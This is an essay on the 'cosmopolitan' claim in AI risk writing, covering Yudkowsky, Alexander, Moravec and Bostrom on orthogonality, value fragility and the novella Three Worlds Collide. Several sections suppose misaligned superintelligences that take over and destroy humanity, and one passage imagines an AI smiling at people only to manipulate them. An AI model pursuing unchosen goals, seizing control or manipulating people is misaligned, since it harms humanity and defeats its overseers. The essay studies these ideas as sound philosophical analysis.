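# Cosmopolitan Value in AI Risk: Is the Fear About Humanity as Such?

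## What the claim says

In writing on AI risk, "cosmopolitan value" means value as judged by someone who expects unfamiliar beings to have worthwhile lives, even before understanding those lives. The term matters because many writers who warn that AI could destroy humanity add that they would welcome good non-human successors and fear only AIs whose futures would be worth almost nothing. That statement is the cosmopolitan claim.

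Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out this claim in *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry on the wiki Arbital that he last edited in January 2017. He responds to a critic who knows that people have often found strangers' ways repugnant and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own. The critic assumes that anyone who argues against letting AIs build whatever civilization they like never learned this lesson. Yudkowsky has the accused reply that they would be "fine with a weird and wonderful intergalactic civilization full of non-organic beings". They are horrified by the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips and is a stock example of an AI with worthless goals. They say that anyone who really understood what went on in its universe would share the horror. On Yudkowsky's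 account, the two sides have "a difference of empirical predictions", not a disagreement about how widely to care.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two futures that humans don't run, and he objects only to the pessimistic one. In the optimistic one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. The robots have political squabbles, monuments, and art that humans could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everybody, does only the science that helps it make paperclips, and erases human history because the records contain usable atoms.

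He also thinks the default outcome lies somewhere between the two, which complicates Yudkowsky's contrast. Two people could agree on every detail of such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

### Bodies, descent, minds and values

A person who says she could accept a non-human future might be giving up biological bodies, descent from humans, human-like minds, or human values.

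Yudkowsky and Nate Soares readily accept that a mind can matter without a human body. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), they say that they care about minds that run on transistors as well as minds that run on neurons. In *Losing the Future*, they doubt that they care much whether the inhabitants of the far future have two eyes or five. Both pieces are from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

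The claim doesn't require valuable beings to be descended from humans, either. Yudkowsky's 2017 entry describes an alien civilization with no human origins that looks bizarre at first but turns out, once better understood, to be worth as much as our own galaxy.

Human-like minds are harder to give up, and the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel refuses to. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* he makes it an axiom that the future must stay recognizably human, because our ability to tell good outcomes from bad fades as minds become less like ours. He asks what murder would mean to a digital consciousness that can copy itself without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept minds that are not human-like, but they want the future to keep several features that humans happen to have, with people who care about one another and live full, varied lives. They think galaxies packed with copies of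 the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at its maximum forever, would probably be a tragedy. Alexander similarly looks for consciousness, distinct individuals, and art and curiosity that go beyond what some other goal requires. An intelligent species could fail to meet these demands without being anything like a paperclip maximizer.

Yudkowsky and Soares care about the welfare of a mind even if its values are nothing like their own. In philosophical terms, they treat it as a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. That does not mean they would put it in charge. They argue that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that such a mind with a head start would take the resources that any other civilization in its region needed. They can imagine a diverse future civilization making room, with guardrails, for aliens who care nothing for variety or sentience,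 but they would not give those aliens absolute power.

They also don't want to preserve the values people hold today. A civilization locked forever into twenty-first-century values sounds "outright dystopian" to them. But they still judge futures as good or bad by a standard they get from human minds.

### The standard behind the claim

Yudkowsky's entry draws on what he calls volitional metaethics. Metaethics asks what sort of property goodness is, rather than which things are good. On this view, described in a companion entry, *Normative extrapolated volition*, what is right for a person to want is what her present way of deciding would arrive at if it improved in certain directions. In that entry's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring her lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what you know.

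In Yudkowsky's version, the improved person knows more facts, has considered more arguments, and understands herself better, perhaps with more self-control. Arguments that persuade her merely by exploiting flaws in her brain do not count. Her values on reflection are what she would value after learning more, thinking longer and settling her inner conflicts in ways she endorses.

On this view, a person can be wrong about what is right. The entry compares this to counting. Six apples on a table have no tag reading "6", but someone can still miscount them, and a pill that changed her count would not change the number of apples. Likewise, a pill that made murder seem right would not make it right. So an alien civilization can have great worth even if it seems pointless to every human alive, provided that humans would come to value it once they understood it.

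The same theory explains why moral arguments would not change what a paperclip maximizer does. It follows whatever plan yields the most paperclips, and it has no mistaken moral opinion that an argument could correct.

This only partly justifies the phrase "empirical predictions". One prediction is about what the AI would build, which is an ordinary though difficult forecast. The other is about what people would conclude on full reflection, and nobody can run that process, as the companion entry acknowledges. The theory also defines "right" by the reflection of each person at a particular moment. A critic who expects her own reflection to end somewhere other than Yudkowsky's can therefore accept his whole forecast and still insist that they differ in values. Hardly anyone would do that over paperclips, but plenty of people might over one of Alexander's in-between futures.

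Yudkowsky's second reason, which needs no metaethics, is that people have widened their circle of concern over history. This supports a presumption in favor of strangers who have lives of some kind, but it helps much less in deciding whether a given machine has a life at all. People who once dismissed foreigners were presumably just as sure that a closer look would change nothing.

### Why intelligence would not be enough

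The orthogonality thesis implies that high intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will work out what is good and then do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, asks the reader to suppose that an alien credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. The skill involved is optimization, which means finding actions that push the world toward states that rank high on some measure, and it works for any measure.

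A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users want it to have. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the security association ASIS quotes in *2026 international safety report*, has a slightly wider definition that also counts conflict with the intentions of "society more broadly". Under both definitions, alignment depends on whether the AI's goals match what somebody intended. The cosmopolitan claim is about whether the resulting future is worth anything. An AI that defied its makers and filled a galaxy with curious, affectionate machines would be misaligned, but a cosmopolitan might still be glad of much of what it built.

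### Two worries in the word "doom"

People who talk about AI doom often worry both that people will die and that the long future will be worth little. The essay *Varieties of Doom* distinguishes seven outcomes that the word covers and criticizes debaters for switching between them when it suits them.

One of its examples shows how much the two worries can differ. Suppose AIs kill everyone, but they are a successor species with a temperament close to ours, and they go on to colonize the universe. For the sake of argument, the essay assumes that this future is worth 70 percent of what humans could have achieved. It then compares a 10 percent chance of this outcome with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills perhaps 95 percent of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. Expected deaths are fairly close, at 10 percent of humanity for the AI gamble and about 14 percent for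 the war gamble. But the AI gamble reduces the expected value of the long future by only 3 percent (a tenth of the missing 30 percent), while the war gamble reduces it by nearly 15 percent.

People could also survive into a poor future. In 2023 estimates shown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46 percent. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover that spared humanity would still leave it without power, and would probably make the future much less good.

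The cosmopolitan claim addresses only the worry about the long future and does not justify killing anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call the extinction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", whatever comes afterwards. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to exterminate humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, so they meet his conditions for a good successor, but he would still fight them because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be more willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force.

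### The dilemma

Welcoming other kinds of mind is still in tension with fearing AI. Such strong fear is hard to explain if many kinds of mind would make for a good future, since an AI might well turn out to be one of them. But if few kinds would, the welcome may cover only beings much like us.

A cosmopolitan can sincerely welcome futures shaped by nonhuman goals and still think disaster is likely. If 50 of 1,000 possible goal systems would lead to futures a cosmopolitan could welcome, someone who picks a system at random gets a bad one 95 percent of the time. The welcome is still fairly broad, because many of the 50 may look nothing like human goals. These numbers are invented, and it is far from obvious how to count possible goals. The example also sorts futures into good and bad, whereas *Varieties of Doom* allows for a future that is 70 percent good. Yudkowsky's entry takes the pessimistic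 view that random goals would capture almost none of the available value.

But nobody picks an AI's goals at random. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that the other 950 systems are possible, so it does not imply that anyone does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that the name is misleading because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would turn a claim about what can exist into a claim about what is likely.

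The chance of a good result depends heavily on how much AI training favors welcome systems over unwelcome ones. If training is ten times as likely to produce any given welcome system as any given unwelcome one, the chance rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. A factor of twenty raises it to just over half, and reaching 90 percent would take a factor of 171.

Today's systems get their behavior from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score on a training task. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they know of no law by which this procedure tends to produce minds that care about others or about happiness. They add that a feature such as joy will probably last into the distant future only if something powerful wants it there. *Varieties of Doom* bases its 70 percent figure for the successor on the opposite expectation,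 since the successor starts as a model trained on human culture and has rewards resembling human ones.

Without a known law, the factor is unknown, so we can't assume it equals one. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognize this. When they force themselves to name a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less" than 50 percent, though they say it would not shock them. They think it even less likely that the AI would care about happy experiences in particular. Even that would not satisfy them, since an AI that valued only happiness might build the galaxies of tiny, contented brains.

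## From machine successors to the paperclip maximizer, 1988–2008

Yudkowsky spent several years urging people to build minds greater than their own as fast as they could. He came to fear such minds only when he gave up a belief about what they would do. Because he welcomed them first, his case counts against the suspicion a critic could have that people who fear AI added the cosmopolitan claim afterwards to look generous.

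### Moravec's artificial descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote one of the best-known early works welcoming machine successors. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He forecast a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this future amounted to oblivion.

Moravec had a cultural inheritance in mind. He observed that inventions from movable type onward have sped up the flow of cultural information, and so the pace at which culture evolves. Machines, he thought, could carry on that culture without human bodies. He compared the machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's constant attention, and he expected them to become as complex as people within a century and later to surpass anything we know. Parents don't usually think it a catastrophe when their children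 outlive and outdo them, and on this view humanity needn't think it one if machines do the same. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's book dangerous.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) loosely compared the progress of machines to the evolution of animal intelligence. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers had about the behavioral flexibility of single-celled organisms, while the best computer-controlled robots resembled the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible.

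That parallel is about abilities. A machine could climb every step from invertebrate to human and beyond without picking up anything that a parent would want to hand on. Human children share most of their parents' emotional makeup because they inherit genes for it, and a machine doesn't acquire that makeup just because humans built it. So Moravec's argument needs culture to pass on whatever makes human lives worth living, as well as human know-how. He gave up human bodies but leaned heavily on descent, which Yudkowsky's later version of the welcome does without. (The economist Robin Hanson later took up the phrase "mind children" when he argued that fear of AI is a kind of prejudice.)

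### Yudkowsky's argument for speed

Yudkowsky got his enthusiasm from the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to a mailing list of technological optimists called the Extropians, he recalls reading in Vinge's *True Names* that history would reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which people could no longer understand the world. He says he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

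A few months later he published an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". In *Sites*, an announcement he posted that November, he advertised it as containing the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay also explained why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. Two years later, *Singularity Analysis* nonetheless offered educated guesses about what that life would be like (Yudkowsky, 1998). *The Plan to Singularity* set out the technologies and resources the project would require and proposed an institution to pursue it (Yudkowsky, 1999). The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000.

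The slogan leaves open what would happen to people. The fullest source for the reasoning behind it is Yudkowsky's autobiographical post from September 2008, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, in which he reconstructs the argument of "Eliezer1997", his name for his younger self. He warns that memory is fallible and says that rereading his old writings would be too painful, so the post is better evidence of the argument's outline than of its wording.

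The argument uses expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and building a superintelligence is no better or worse than doing anything else. Let *D* be the advantage of building one if life does have a meaning. Then:

EU(build) − EU(don't build) = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*

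As long as *p* is above zero, only the sign of *D* matters. The young Yudkowsky took *D* to be positive. He reasoned that humans had argued about the meaning of life for a very long time without settling it, so they needed a superintelligence to find the answer.

He replied to people who warned that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity that either doing so would be right, or nothing is right or wrong and so there can be no reason to hold back.

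The step that removes the meaningless case is valid, and would work equally well if every outcome were worth 100 rather than zero, though Yudkowsky now faults his younger self for thinking of utility as a substance with a natural zero. The serious mistake is in the reply about extinction, which omits a third possibility, that some things are right but the superintelligence does something else. He missed it because he assumed, without stating it even to himself, that "should" was pure compulsion, so that "any mind that derived a should would be bound by it".

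He knew the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. He answered that a parallel argument, that real things can only come from other real things, would prove that nothing exists. He thought morality, like existence and consciousness, was too hard a problem for humans, which gave him another reason to want a superintelligence.

The assumption is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby moved to do it. By 2016 Yudkowsky was listing the claim that moral internalism is false as part of the orthogonality thesis, in a challenge that Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. Caplan, an economist who doubts the AI risk argument, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found Yudkowsky's other statements too "jargony" to be sure about.

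The younger Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and would then do it. If the second belief is wrong, a superintelligence could be dangerous even if the first is correct. It might work out precisely what people mean by "right" and use that knowledge only to predict their behavior.

### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky reversed his position gradually. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2001 he recommended "Friendly AI", meaning AI that its makers know to be benevolent, just as a precaution. He still wasn't convinced that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

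The break came from a science fiction story he never finished. Its plot depended on a physical effect that limited the possible outcomes. If event C had to occur, so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The effect involved neither thinking nor evolution. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third example made him ask what all three had in common. His answer was the optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

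This helped because the word "goal" had been misleading him. It suggests someone who wants things, and who can therefore ask whether her wants are wise or realize that her instructions meant something else. Nobody would expect a physical effect that simply makes C happen to do either. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, together with a utility function that scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes.

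He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have pointlessly wiped out humanity. It would have filled the space within its reach with generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He doesn't explain why in the post, but presumably a machine preparing for a purpose it never finds would keep gathering whatever is useful for any purpose. This worthless future would have come from an attempt to serve whatever turned out to matter, not from a goal like making paperclips.

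In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realization to late 2002 and describes the confidence that had sustained the argument. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

These are Yudkowsky's own memories, written down six years later, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Older documents fit the outline. The 1996 slogan confirms that he was in a hurry, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk refers readers to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI for more on how a badly programmed superintelligence might go wrong. That fits Yudkowsky's account of a period when he took the danger seriously but had not yet abandoned his plan.

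Yudkowsky says his flaw was not technophilia or "science fiction exalting the siblinghood of sentience". He kept his sympathy for nonhuman minds but changed his expectations about what a superintelligence would do, which supports his later statement that he and his critics differ in their predictions.

He had changed his metaethics as well as his prediction. In 1997 he thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be bound by what is right, so if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, that would have been evidence that doing so was right. In his later metaethics, the standard is what people would value on reflection, and a superintelligence's rejection of that standard is not evidence against it.

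### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom also started out hoping for something beyond present-day humanity. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he counts it as a disaster if people live on but never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. He calls this a "crunch".

He defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention Homo sapiens. If machines replaced humans and went on to lead lives as rich as any that humans could have had, intelligent life from Earth would continue and fulfill its potential. Read literally, the definition would not count this as an existential disaster, however terrible the replacement might be for the people who lived through it.

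The paper is less consistent than the definition. In the next sentence, Bostrom describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". In a note, he explains posthumans as beings that "we might one day be able to become", which fits enhanced humans better than machines built from scratch. But in another note he allows that a superintelligence might count as a form of posthumanity.

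A badly programmed superintelligence also poses a problem for the definition. Bostrom lists it among the "bangs", sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. But the superintelligence is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it survived, the disaster would not be a bang unless the superintelligence didn't count as life. The case fits better under the clause about curtailed potential. Bostrom also lists flawed superintelligence among the "shrieks", in which some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

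The verdict on a machine successor therefore depends on what counts as potential. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom later restated this as the potential for "desirable future development". A good successor would preserve that potential and a paperclip maximizer would not, but this conclusion depends on what is desirable, which the definition does not specify.

An appendix to the 2002 paper gives a reason to doubt Moravec's trust in cultural evolution. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change them quickly. Those that devoted resources to play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those that devoted everything to growth. Bostrom sees no guarantee that the winning activities would be ones we value, or that they would involve any consciousness, even if the machines descended from human culture in an unbroken line. He thinks avoiding this outcome may require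 a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom's definition is also narrower than the cosmopolitan claim because it considers only the fate of Earth-originating life. If humans died out and wonderful aliens later settled the galaxy, the outcome would still be an existential disaster under his definition, but a cosmopolitan would find much in it to be glad about.

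### Two versions of the paperclip story

In Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, where a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them. The example illustrated what he later named the orthogonality thesis. Many readers have since pictured a more specific scenario, in which a factory owner orders paperclips from a machine that takes the order literally.

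Yudkowsky has since explained that by paperclips he instead meant tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy a goal the AI learned badly. In his account, nobody asked for paperclips or intended the AI to make them.

A similar idea appears in Yudkowsky's dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which he took up in *Magical Categories* in 2008. Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then base their values on what they had learned. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied that a system better than humans at reading expressions would certainly not be fooled by such pictures.

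Hibbard was surely right that the system could tell the difference, but it could go wrong without being fooled. If every smile in its training examples belongs to a happy person, the examples fit the goal of making smile-shaped patterns as well as they fit the goal of making people happy. A system that had learned to value the patterns could recognize that a molecular smile had no person behind it and still value it.

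So Yudkowsky had the idea of a badly learned goal by 2008, which makes his account of the paperclips believable but doesn't prove that he meant this from the beginning. *My Naturalistic Awakening* uses paperclips only to illustrate that an optimizer could have such a goal, and doesn't discuss how it might acquire one.

In the factory story a person picks the goal and words it carelessly. The obvious remedy is to word it better, or to build a machine that grasps what people mean, and a skeptic can fairly ask why a superintelligence would misunderstand a simple order. That question doesn't touch the molecular version, in which the AI may understand exactly what its makers wanted. Better instructions would not help, because the instructions never became its goal. The makers would need to control which goals their training produces. (Writers still argue over whether the paperclip example gives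 a misleading picture of real AI systems.)

The choice of version also affects how much argument the cosmopolitan claim needs. Hardly anyone needs persuading that a universe of paperclips is worthless. But a goal that nobody chose could be a taste for molecular smiles, or it could be a strange form of curiosity or affection. To expect disaster from unchosen goals in general, Yudkowsky needs a further argument that a goal can differ only slightly from human values and still lead to the loss of almost everything of worth.

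## The argument that value is fragile, 2009–2017

Yudkowsky made that further argument in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson also wrote. He holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit, in detail, both human morals and human "metamorals", the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. He says this claim relies on more of his earlier posts than any other, about three quarters of them, and he mostly states the conclusion without repeating the arguments.

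He doesn't lay out his premises in order, but they come to something like this:

1. Valuable things come about because an agent that values them acts to create them.
2. A good future needs several separate things, and losing certain ones, even one alone, would leave it worth almost nothing.
3. Humans value these things because of their particular evolutionary history. Most possible minds don't, and intelligence alone would not make them do so.
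4. An agent that lacks one of these values won't see the lack as a mistake, because it judges every change by the goals it already has.
5. So if an agent takes control of the future without inheriting human values in detail, it will very probably lack something essential, and nothing will put it back.

Conclusion: a future under such an agent will contain almost nothing of worth.

The first premise is too strong as a general rule. Natural selection has no values, yet it produced humans and everything they care about. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes of the "morally miraculous stupidity" of evolution. The premise is more plausible once a powerful agent controls all the matter within its reach and leaves little to chance.

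Yudkowsky expects a critic to call this provincial, and he answers, as he later did in his wiki entry, that he would welcome alien civilizations. He adds that people who would leave the future unguided imagine only strange worlds they could admire, never one covered in paperclips. Their wish for many kinds of mind is itself a value that only some humans hold and that a paperclip maximizer would not share.

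### Minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky supports the second premise by imagining three minds, each with almost all of human value. One lacks only boredom, so it finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. The mind might still be happy, but its life would no longer contain variety or learning. If it forgot each replay, it would never notice the repetition.

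Whether this future is worth almost nothing depends on how much a repeat is worth. Suppose the experience is worth *v* the first time and each replay is worth a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. Then *N* experiences are worth

*v* + *vr* + *vr*² + … + *vr*ᴺ⁻¹ = *v*(1 − *r*ᴺ) / (1 − *r*)

which is always less than *v* / (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.99, a trillion replays are worth less than a hundred fresh experiences of the same quality. So Yudkowsky doesn't need repeats to be worthless. He needs their value to keep shrinking, and it might not. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky had posted earlier that month, someone points out that eating strawberries every six months may not match the first time, but needn't keep getting worse. If every replay is worth at least some fixed amount, the total grows for as long as the replays continue.

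Another commenter there sees no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once people have met obligations such as preventing suffering elsewhere. This commenter cares about anyone who can suffer, so someone with very broad concern can still disagree with Yudkowsky about boredom. *God mode is boring* is closer to Yudkowsky's view. It argues that judging value only by pleasure and pain leaves out interestingness, and that this explains why people recoil from the philosopher Derek Parfit's imagined world of countless lives barely worth living.

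Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had described human boredom at all, and asked whether it was "the Eliezer concept of boring". He observed that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. They want a new car or a promotion for the status, and don't expect to learn anything from it. Someone replied that these lives vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that the same people would find a world as repetitive as one video game level unbearable. That seems right, but it supports only a modest version of the value. Yudkowsky had suggested that an activity becomes boring when it stops teaching new insights, and Hanson's examples still count against that.

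The second mind enjoys the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a device that would give its user any experience she liked. The future loses real achievements and real relationships. Someone who thinks only experience matters will deny that anything has gone wrong, but someone who also cares about truth will see a serious loss. Even that person might think such a life has half the value of a real one, in which case the future isn't close to worthless.

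In the last case the mind values everything humans value except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody enjoys them because the mind isn't conscious. Here the broad-minded observer has the most reason to agree, since even the widest concern for others has no one to include. Even so, one reader of *Value is Fragile* asked how anything that mastered space travel, fusion and the dismantling of planets could be dull. Someone who values knowledge or skill for its own sake could accept that point. Yudkowsky also admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. If high intelligence always brings consciousness, no future run by a superintelligence can fail in this way.

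### Where boredom and sympathy come from

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. An agent that is still learning about the world has to choose between using the best option it knows and looking for a better one, and boredom pushes people to look. On his account, an ideal agent would explore only while exploring helped it achieve its goals. A paperclip maximizer would put great effort into research early on, do less as discoveries dried up, and spend most of its existence repeating the most efficient method it knew.

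People want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks this desire evolved because it made people explore, and that they now have it whether or not it helps, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. A skeptic commenting on *Value is Fragile*, in the thread *What is human morals and metamorals*, compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to score positions. The skeptic argued that anyone who knew the aim was to win could discard the parts and work out new ones. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue took joy in those parts whether or not it won, it would care about the parts themselves, and winning would be only its programmers' aim.

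Later psychology partly supports Yudkowsky's account. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) propose in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the choice between exploring and exploiting. They also think it reasonable to suppose that information-seeking came to have its own value, apart from immediate reward, "through evolution or development". The possibility of development counts against the third premise, because if a creature can come to value novelty by learning during its lifetime, a machine that learns might do so too.

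Human boredom is also particular. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, and recoloring an old game level doesn't make it new to them. Aliens who found the recolored level new might spend their whole history playing what we would consider one game. Aliens with a stricter standard of novelty than ours might look at one day of one human life and have no interest in seeing any others.

Yudkowsky puts sympathy ahead of boredom on his list of what matters most, and in *Sympathetic Minds* he explains how it arose. He distinguishes it from empathy, which he defines as predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into a similar state. Brains were too complicated for our ancestors to work out from scratch, so they used their own as a model. Sympathy goes further and makes a person hurt when someone else hurts. He suspects it began with care for children and siblings and spread to allies,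 because someone who winces when her friends do will avoid angering them in many kinds of situations.

An AI could skip both steps by building a separate model of a person and consulting it without feeling anything the person feels. Yudkowsky suggests imagining how a person would regard a machine with some levers that produce coins and others that fire a bullet. A paperclip maximizer that still needed human help would regard people the same way, and might learn to smile at them because smiling worked. This is a good argument that intelligence doesn't require sympathy. It is weaker evidence about machines that learn from people, and writers still disagree about whether such machines would come to care about others.

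Yudkowsky doesn't think these traits are unique to humans. In *In Praise of Boredom* he says that if an alien species independently evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, "we might even want to be friends". This is a much weaker condition than detailed inheritance from human morals. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* rated the chance that an evolved alien would feel something like pleasure and pain as high, that it would have humanlike boredom as medium, and that it would have a sense of humor as low. For a paperclip maximizer, the ratings were medium, low and low. So the thesis can't literally hold for "any" future without human inheritance. It makes more sense as a claim about the future that starts from Earth, where humans are the only known source of these values.

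Hanson wrote in the same thread that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values, or whether such good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so the path looks fortunate to them, as it would to any species that liked its own values.

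This addresses the luck but doesn't answer the second half of Hanson's question, why the stage after ours should turn out so much worse by our standard than the stage that produced us.

### Aliens who eat their children

The day after publishing *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky began publishing the novella *Three Worlds Collide*. He says he wrote it partly to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics", the attempt to explain morality as part of the natural world. The story is a harder test of his openness to nonhuman value than the paperclip example, because its aliens have minds, cultures and morals.

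In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets crystalline beings who have art, science fiction, honor and friendship and no longer fight wars. Each parent may have a hundred children and eats almost all of them. The children can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The practice began when the aliens' ancestors kept their young in shared pens and couldn't feed them all. Tribes that ate some of the young raised healthier survivors, and they punished any parent who spared her own children. The aliens' other moral feelings grew out of the same emotions, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". They later gained the technology to have fewer children but chose not to use it.

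One of the crew asks whether they could convince the Babyeaters, as the crew calls them, that eating babies is wrong. The officer responsible for the crew's sanity doubts it. The ship's expert on alien psychology fears that success would be worse, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves for so great a crime. The novelist Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* on how much trouble the crew has explaining why eating babies is wrong.

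Leaving the Babyeaters alone would respect the adults' values but abandon the children. Someone who cares about every kind of mind can't ignore conscious victims just because their killers have an unfamiliar culture, and the crew soon considers force. Welcoming strange beings therefore doesn't mean accepting everything they do. In the story, that conclusion comes from caring about more minds and has little to do with human customs.

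Then a stronger species, the Super Happy People, arrives and applies the same reasoning to humans. They have eliminated their own suffering, and they see humans as another species that lets its children suffer and defends the suffering as part of a meaningful life. They propose to stop the Babyeaters from eating conscious children and to alter humans so that they no longer feel pain. In return, they offer to take on some of the other species' values.

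Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal" one, humanity undergoes the change. In the "True" one, the crew destroys an inhabited star system to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing everyone who can't leave in time. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the Normal ending is better.

People who would reform the Babyeaters but refuse to let the Super Happy People reform humans need to explain the difference. They could say that the Babyeaters kill their children against the children's will, whereas many human adults would choose to keep pain for what comes with it. But human infants don't choose pain either. Accepting the Super Happy People's changes is more consistent, though it means letting stronger strangers rewrite human minds because they find human life intolerable. One question raised on TV Tropes is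 why all three civilizations assume that others must adopt their way of life. A cosmopolitan might welcome the Super Happy People as neighbors, or even as heirs to the galaxy, and still fight to stop them from altering anyone by force.

The story also fits badly with the thesis published the day before. The Babyeaters inherited nothing from humans, yet their civilization holds love, discovery and literature along with an enormous amount of terror, so "almost nothing of worth" describes it poorly. Some readers will think such a civilization worse than a universe of paperclips, because nobody suffers in the latter.

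### From random goals to trained ones

Yudkowsky's 2009 thesis measures the future by human morals, so a critic could accept it without being troubled. In his later wiki entry, Yudkowsky suggests a version for cosmopolitans, the "Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value". It holds that agents with random utility functions would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the value that the reachable universe could provide, as judged by an observer who understands exactly what is going on and tries to be very embracing. This version is harder to dismiss as prejudice, but it covers only random goals, whereas the 2009 thesis applied to any goals not inherited from humans.

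The entry states the idea in a sentence and doesn't argue for it. A defender of the 2009 post had compared hoping for a good outcome to hoping that a randomly chosen lottery ticket wins: "big space, small target, poor aim". The space of possible goals is big, but the size of the target is much less clear.

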